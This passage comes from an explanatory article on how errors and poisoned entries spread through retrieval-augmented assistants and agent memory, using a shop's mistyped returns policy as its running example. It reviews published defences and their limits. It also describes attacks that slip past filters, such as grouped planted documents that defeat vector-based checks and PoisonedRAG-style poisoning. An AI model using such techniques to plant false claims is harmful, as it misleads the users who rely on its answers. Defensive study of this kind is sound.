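Search-optimised articles were overrepresented among the top results, but the answers stayed about as accurate, probably because the articles were more often correct than the original pages they replaced (67% against 52%, as judged by a separate model). The misleading articles were correct only 38% of the time, but they did less damage than one might expect because they ranked poorly and the answering model almost never cited them.

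Yu and colleagues call their first finding a collapse in diversity, meaning that most search results came from generated sources. They didn't measure whether the answers became more alike. They also never added the answers to the store, so their experiment shows how generated articles can affect search results but doesn't test what happens when a model keeps reading its own output.

### Alike or false

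The table sets out what each study found on the two outcomes.

| Study | Did the output become more alike? | Did it become less accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | It resembled the retrieved records more closely as the tasks became more similar | Yes, for two of the three agents, when they stored everything |
| Wang and colleagues | Not measured | Success was lower when agents kept their advice |
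| Druck and Smith | Yes | Not measured |
| Chen and colleagues | The retrieved texts did | No, on average |
| Yu and colleagues | Not measured | Slightly, but only with misleading articles and keyword search |

A simple model shows how answers can become identical without becoming less accurate on average. Suppose 60% of the shop assistant's replies say 90 days and 40% say 30 days, perhaps because it sometimes finds a correct leaflet. In each round, it writes ten replies, each copied from a randomly chosen reply in the previous round. The expected share that says 90 days stays at 60%, but the actual share varies randomly between rounds until it reaches zero or 100%, after which it can't change. There is a 60% chance that all the replies end up wrong and a 40% chance that they all end up right.

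Let $H_t$ be the average probability that two different replies from round t disagree, and let N be the number of replies per round. Two replies in the next round copy the same earlier reply with probability 1/N, in which case they must agree, so

$$H_t = H_0\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^t$$

With ten replies, random copying shrinks disagreement by a tenth each round. In the Replace All simulation, the model had nine chances to copy its earlier answers, so random copying would leave about 39% of the original disagreement. For the comparison questions, fewer than 30% of pairs of answers matched at the start. Random copying would have raised this to about 70% by the end, but over 90% matched.

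The extra agreement probably arises because the models read all their sources together and favour whatever is common, rather than copying one article at random. Druck and Smith found that items generally appeared in more answers than sources, and that their frequency in the answers levelled off once about five of the ten sources mentioned them. An item in half the sources could therefore appear in almost every answer.

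If the loop amplifies whatever most replies already contain, the shop's share of wrong replies will almost certainly rise from 60% to 100%. If the share had started at 40%, the loop would probably have removed the error. As with majority voting, repetition helps on questions the model usually gets right and does harm on those it usually gets wrong. An average over many questions can hide both effects, which may be why accuracy hardly moved in *Spiral of Silence*.

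### From simulations to the open web

In all three search studies, the researchers put the generated documents into the store themselves. On the real web, somebody would have to publish a model's answer, a search engine would have to rank the page highly, and the same model would have to find it when someone asked the same question. The simulations assume some or all of these steps.

These studies also leave out most of what people write in the meantime. *RAG Collapse* adds no new human-written pages. In *Spiral of Silence*, human-written texts fell below 10% of the top 50 results after ten rounds, but by then the five models had written 50 texts for each question, enough to fill all 50 places. That result shows that the search methods did little to keep model-written texts out of the top results, but it doesn't predict how much model-written text there will be.

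Some evidence comes from live products. Druck and Smith estimate that 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited for their questions in January 2026 were at least partly AI-written, rising to 42.7% in June. Nobody knows how many of those pages repeated ChatGPT's own answer to the same question, which is the kind that caused collapse in the simulations. The simulations started from the January pages, and at that stage the answers to more than 90% of the comparison questions still varied, so any loop already running on the web had not yet made most of those answers identical.

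A small private collection of documents may resemble the simulations more than the web does. If the shop's employees paste the assistant's replies into the page of common questions, they insert the documents themselves, as the researchers did. The search tool covers only a few hundred passages, and no outsider is likely to add a page with the correct returns period.

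## Where a bad entry can be caught, and what deletion leaves behind

The shop has to catch the typo itself. An employee can check the passage before it enters the store, the assistant can compare passages each time it answers, or someone can trace the error after a customer complains. A check before storage happens once and protects every later read. Comparing passages takes extra work for every answer, but it also covers entries that nobody checked. Tracing can't begin until at least one customer has received a wrong answer.

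### When a check at writing pays for itself

Suppose an employee takes a few minutes to compare a new passage with the official policy, which costs the shop $2. The check saves money only if the passage is bad and the employee notices, but it then prevents every wrong answer that the passage would have caused. It is worth its cost C when

$$C < q\, d\, W L$$

Here q is the chance that the passage is bad, d is the catch rate (the chance that the check finds an error if there is one), W is the expected number of wrong answers if the error gets through, and L is the average loss per wrong answer. The table uses invented values of 1% for q, 80% for d and $0.10 for L.

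| Passage | Questions in 30 days | Wrong answers if the passage is bad | Benefit of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns period | 6,000 | 3,240 | $2.59 |
| A rule that few customers ask about | 100 | 54 | $0.04 |

The $2 check pays for itself on the returns passage, but nearly all of the $2 is wasted on the obscure rule. The check breaks even at 2,500 wrong answers, or about 4,600 questions. The shop should therefore spend its checking time on the passages it expects customers to rely on most. Only an automatic check costing a cent or two would be worthwhile for the obscure rule.

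The benefit also depends on how long the error would last without the check. If somebody would notice the typo within three days, W is 324 and the check is worth 26 cents. If nobody would notice for a year, W is 39,420 and the check is worth about $32.

The shop can't be certain how often customers will need a new passage. One compromise is to check a passage only after the system has read it 200 times. At an adoption rate of 0.6, a bad passage would cause 120 wrong answers before the check. If the chance that a passage is bad is 1%, the expected loss from waiting is 12 cents, and the shop spends nothing checking passages that never reach 200 reads.

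### The cost of false alarms

A check can also reject a correct passage. If it does so with probability f, and each rejection costs the shop V, the condition becomes

$$C + (1-q)\, f\, V < q\, d\, W L$$

For the returns passage, the check's benefit exceeds its $2 cost by only 59 cents. If the check rejects 1% of good passages, it is still worth running as long as each mistaken rejection costs less than about $60. If it rejects 40%, that limit falls to about $1.50.

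*Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of screening for agents' memories, describes how over-cautious screening could reject about two in five harmless memories about security topics. The agent would then be unable to remember anything about its own configuration.

More thorough checking can make false alarms more common. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tests this by giving a checker more points to verify while leaving the memory unchanged, so any fall in the memory's score must come from the extra checking. The paper calls this effect accumulated verification noise. For example, if one failure were enough for rejection, a check with ten independent parts that each wrongly failed 2% of good entries would reject about 18% of them.

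*ConsistencyGate* (2026) proposes measuring both kinds of mistake. The contamination rate is the share of stored entries that are false, and admission recall is the share of correct candidates that the check lets in. Suppose 10 of 1,000 new passages are bad, and a check catches eight of them but also rejects 5% of the good ones. The contamination rate falls from 1% to about 0.2%, and admission recall is 95%. However, the contamination rate counts every entry equally, so customers may hardly notice the improvement if one of the two missed passages is the one on returns.

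### What a check compares the entry with

A check's catch rate depends on the kind of error. In *Utility Under Attack*, screening caught 83% of the attacks it was designed for, which hide instructions in text from outside sources, but it refused none of 360 poisoned memories of another kind. When the catch rate d is zero, the check has no benefit, however many people would have read the entry.

A check for honest mistakes can also fail completely if it uses the wrong reference. *ConsistencyGate* counts a memory as correct if it agrees with the conversation or document it came from. This would catch the assistant's mistake of storing "Mark" when the user had said "Joseph". But it would pass a memory that gives a 90-day returns period, because that matches the mistyped handbook. To catch the typo, the employee has to check the handbook against another source.

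### A limit on checks that see only vectors

Automatic checks on vectors, such as the hub check that Pathak and Sharma proposed in June 2026, need little enough computation to run on every new document. Two months later, their paper *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) showed how such checks can fail. The researchers added groups of ten documents, each group aimed at one question. No document matched enough test queries to look like a hub, but each group filled all ten places in the results for its question. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model then repeated the planted claim for 88% of the target questions, and never did so without the planted documents.

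Looking at documents in groups did not solve the problem. Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of attacks and legitimate uploads, using every signal they could compute from the vectors. Set to flag 1% of legitimate uploads, it caught 4.2% of the attacks. They also prove that no check of this type can do better than

$$\text{catch rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} \le \mathrm{TV}$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the vectors of attacks and legitimate uploads are. It runs from 0, if the two have identical distributions, to 1, if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.1, a check that flagged 1% of legitimate uploads could catch at most 11% of attacks.

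How much this limit matters in practice depends on what legitimate users upload. The classifier separated attacks perfectly from batches of ordinary documents, but failed to separate them from batches that the researchers had placed in the same thinly covered regions of the vector space to represent uploads on niche subjects. Pathak and Sharma don't measure how often real users upload such batches.

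They also claim more in their abstract than they prove. They write that the attack defeats every filter applied before storage, but their proof covers only checks that use the new documents' vectors and a set of test queries. It doesn't cover checking who supplied a document or having an employee look up the returns policy.

Once people start asking questions, the system can also track which documents those questions retrieve. Pathak and Sharma built a detector that flags recently added documents when they dominate the results for one question but are rarely retrieved for others. In a test with 300 attacks and 300 legitimate uploads, it caught every attack with a 1% false-alarm rate. They acknowledge that it would work less well on popular questions, which many people ask in different words. It would also miss the shop's typo, because many questions retrieve the returns passage.

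### Answering from each passage separately

If a bad passage gets into the store, the system can still limit its influence on each answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called isolate-then-aggregate in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The model answers the question separately from each retrieved passage, and the system then combines the answers, so a bad passage can corrupt only one of them. Their system, RobustRAG, is one of the defences in the 2025 benchmark described earlier.

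Suppose the shop's assistant retrieves five passages, answers from each one separately, and gives the majority answer. Passages that don't mention the returns period produce "I don't know", which the assistant ignores.

| Passages with 30 days | Passages with 90 days | Passages on other subjects | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 30 days |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 30 days |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | Tie |
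| 0 | 1 | 4 | 90 days |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 90 days |

Voting keeps the answer correct in the top two rows. The fourth row shows the shop's current situation, in which only one handbook passage covers the subject, so the wrong answer gets the only vote. In the last row, employees have copied the typo into two more documents, and the wrong answer gets more votes than the correct one.

For questions with a fixed set of possible answers, Xiang and colleagues' method guarantees the result if the winning answer's lead in votes among the good passages is larger than the number of bad passages. With one bad passage, a lead of two votes is enough. They say the method works only if useful good passages outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a person couldn't work out the answer from the passages alone. Pathak and Sharma's attack defeats such a vote by filling every retrieved place with malicious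 passages.

Counting votes is harder when the answers are free text, since "30 days" and "You have thirty days from delivery" mean the same thing. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. RobustRAG lowers the cut-off when few passages produce an answer. If only one does, all its keywords are kept, which would include the shop's "90 days".

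A different version for longer texts combines the predictions as the model writes. At each step, it adds up the separate runs' probabilities for each possible next word. No passage can add more than 1 to a word's total. If the leading word is not far enough ahead, the model uses the word it would have chosen without retrieval.

### What isolation costs when the store is clean

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when not under attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer on 38% of the questions, whatever the malicious text contained. Their evaluation mostly assumes one malicious passage among ten. In tests against two kinds of attack, the defence cut the success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

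Isolation therefore did not seem to reduce accuracy in that test, but the test used only Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. RobustRAG did much worse under attack in the 2025 benchmark, but that benchmark apparently planted enough texts to fill all five places, so bad passages could outnumber good ones.

Some questions also need more than one passage. If one page gives the returns period and another excludes sale items, answering a question about a sale coat takes both. Xiang and colleagues allow the system to put several neighbouring passages in each group. With ten passages in groups of two, the model gives five answers, each based on more information, but one bad passage affects a fifth of the votes instead of a tenth. Putting all ten in one group is the same as using the ordinary system, which has no protection.

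The model runs once for each of the five passages and once more for the final answer, so each question takes six runs instead of one. For the shop's 6,000 monthly questions about returns, that means 36,000 runs a month to guard against an error that a $2 check would probably have caught.

Voting can delay a correction. If the shop changes its policy and updates one passage but leaves three old ones in place, the old period wins by three votes to one. An ordinary model might take the new passage's later date into account, but voting gives that passage no extra weight.

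Adding correct passages may help more than changing how the model reads passages. On SQuAD, another question set in the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, adding correct passages alone, without voting, cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 91% to 4%.

### Ranking trusted sources higher

A system can also favour entries from sources it trusts. If it adds a trust score, weighted by $w_t$, to a similarity score, weighted by $w_s$, an untrusted entry ranks above a trusted one only when

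$$\text{similarity advantage} > \frac{w_t \times \text{trust difference}}{w_s}$$

In *Utility Under Attack*, a poisoned entry needed a similarity advantage above 0.175 to rank first under the system's original weights. Poisoned entries worded like the expected question had an advantage of 0.32, so they ranked first every time. Changing the weights raised the threshold to 0.544, and the same entries no longer exceeded it.

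This method could backfire for the shop. The handbook would be the shop's most trusted source, so its high trust score would rank the typo above a correct leaflet.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

When a customer reports a wrong answer, somebody has to find the entry behind it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system called RAGForensics for this purpose. It works as follows:

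1. A user reports a question and the wrong answer.
2. The system retrieves the top five passages for that question.
3. A language model judges whether each passage encourages the reported answer, ignoring whether the answer is true.
4. The system sets aside the passages that do and searches again.
5. It stops when it has found five passages that don't encourage the answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on three question sets and three attacks, with 50 wrong answers for each combination and five planted texts per question. It classified between 97.4% and 99.6% of passages correctly, wrongly flagging at most 2.7% of the good passages and missing at most 3.2% of the planted ones. When they disguised the planted texts, for example by inserting the correct answer, its accuracy was still at least 96.4%.

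A simpler method is to ask the answering model which passages it used. This was right for 83% to 100% of passages, so it sometimes matched the more complex method but was often much worse. Filters for unnatural text often missed every planted passage.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, a detector would wrongly flag about one good passage in every seven reports, because it has to check five passages per search.

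The tests used only planted texts, but the method would probably also find an honest mistake, since the judge looks for passages that support the reported answer. For the same reason, deleting passages automatically is risky. If a customer wrongly reports "30 days" as an error because she wants more time, the system would flag every passage with the correct policy. Somebody has to confirm that the reported answer is wrong before removing anything.

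Tracing can also show whether a wrong answer came from the store. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing the flagged passages and asking the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, they attribute it to the model and add a correct passage to the store to correct it. The shop would need to switch off its answer cache for this test, because the cache might return the old answer and make the error seem to come from the model.

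The method doesn't work on attacks that cause random errors instead of one chosen answer. It also depends on users noticing the error. A customer who is wrongly told she has 90 days to return a coat may not notice until the shop refuses it after day 30. By then, about 3,240 other customers could have been told the same thing.

Lu and colleagues mention RAGOrigin, another system meant to trace a wrong answer to the entries responsible for it. They did not test either tracing system against ToxicRAG, so we don't know how well tracing works on documents that present a false answer as a recent change.

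### What remains after the shop deletes the passage

If somebody finds the handbook passage and deletes it, the system can't read it again, but other entries may already depend on it. The following chain starts with that passage, H.

1. The assistant reads H and tells a customer she has 90 days.
2. An employee pastes the reply into the page of common questions, which creates a new entry, F.
3. Another customer asks whether he can exchange a gift from two months ago. The assistant reads F and replies, "Yes, you can still exchange it." The cache saves this reply as C.
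4. A third customer asks the same question, and the cache returns C without running the model.

F and C both descend from H, although the assistant did not read H when it wrote C. Three customers have received wrong answers, one of them from the cache.

| Entries deleted | Bad entries left | What later customers may hear |
|---|---|---|
| H | F and C | 90 days for returns, and yes to late gift exchanges |
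| H and F | C | Yes to late gift exchanges |
| H and C | F | 90 days for returns, and yes to late gift exchanges once the cache refills |
| H, F and C | None | Whatever the model says without a policy to read |

In the third row, clearing the cache helps only until the next customer asks about a gift, when the assistant reads F and saves the same wrong reply. In the last row, the assistant still doesn't have the correct 30-day policy, so the shop has to add a passage that states it.

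Searching the store for "90 days" would find H and F but miss C, because C's text contains no number. The cache validity checks described earlier would not help either, since C is a reply to exactly the question the third customer asked.

Wang and colleagues state the general rule in an appendix to *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Let $D^-$ be the descendants in the store before a deletion, $D^+$ those left afterwards, and R the set of entries deleted. Let M be the records of what the agent did, before and after in the same way. Then

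$$D^{+} = D^{-} \setminus R, \qquad M^{+} = M^{-}$$

The backslash means "except those in". If R contains only the original entry, every descendant remains. The records of past actions also remain, so error reproduction can continue. This rule follows from what deletion does, so it needs no experiment. Wang and colleagues add that the damage need not be permanent, since somebody can delete the descendants too. Agents that discard their conclusions after each task, or store only results that pass a strict check, leave fewer descendants to find.

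### A test of withdrawn facts

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tests what happens when a memory system marks a fact as withdrawn. Agents chose an unsafe action in 358 of 810 trials (44.2%) when search results were unfiltered, and in none of 810 when a filter removed withdrawn facts from the results.

That perfect result came from trials in which the agents couldn't write to memory. In a further test, the researchers took the runs in which an agent had acted on a withdrawn fact, then saved the agent's decision to memory in the usual way. The new record had no withdrawal mark, so the filter had no basis for removing it. In 22 runs, the system kept the record as current, and in 19 of these the agent made an unsafe choice at the next step even with the filter on.

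The 19 out of 22 figure covers only runs in which the agent had already made the mistake and the system had kept the record, so it isn't an overall failure rate. But the comparison directly shows the problem with F, because the filter worked as intended on the original fact and had no effect on the agent's own note about it.

### What the store has to log

To repair the whole chain, the shop needs three kinds of record to follow it from H to C and on to the customers.

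| The log records | The shop can then find |
|---|---|
| Who or what wrote each entry, when, and from which source | The original file, and other entries from the same source |
| Which entries the system used for each answer, including cache hits, and who received it | Every answer that H, F or C could have affected |
| Which answer or action each new entry came from | F and C |

The repair starts with a list that contains only H. The shop finds every answer that used an entry on the list, adds any entries that came from those answers, and repeats this until it finds nothing new. H leads to the first reply, which leads to F. F leads to the gift reply, which leads to C, and C leads to the customer who received the cached answer. If any of these links is missing from the log, the search stops there.

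If an employee deletes H from the index but leaves the typo in the handbook file, the error will return the next time software rebuilds the index from that file.

The search finds every entry that H might have affected, including many that it didn't. Wang and colleagues stress that their records show what an agent had in its prompt, not what influenced it. The shop's assistant reads H about 2,400 times a month for questions about card refunds, where the returns period is irrelevant. An employee therefore has to read the listed entries and remove only those that depend on the mistake.

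A log also needs to remain usable after the changes it records. Wang and colleagues give each entry a permanent identifier, which stays in the agent's records after the entry is gone. When somebody rewrites or merges entries, the result gets a new identifier. Without these identifiers, an employee who tidied up the page of common questions could break the link between H and F.

*MemSecBench* (2026), a test of poisoned agent memories, compares the contents of memory before and after each write, because a successful save command doesn't prove that the false information was stored. It also examines the changed entries together, because several fragments that look harmless alone can combine into a false statement. A repair that checked entries one at a time could miss that statement.

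Within the shop, the hardest step to trace is probably the one where the employee pasted the reply. Software can automatically record its own reads and writes, but not where a person copied a sentence from. The shop could add a button that copies a reply with its identifier, or search for entries that closely resemble past answers. Neither method would find a copy a customer had posted on a public forum.

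Changing the stored record also can't help the customer who still plans to return her coat on day 60. If the shop logged who received which answer, it can write to her before the 30 days run out. Otherwise, it will have to decide whether to honour the 90 days when she brings the coat in.
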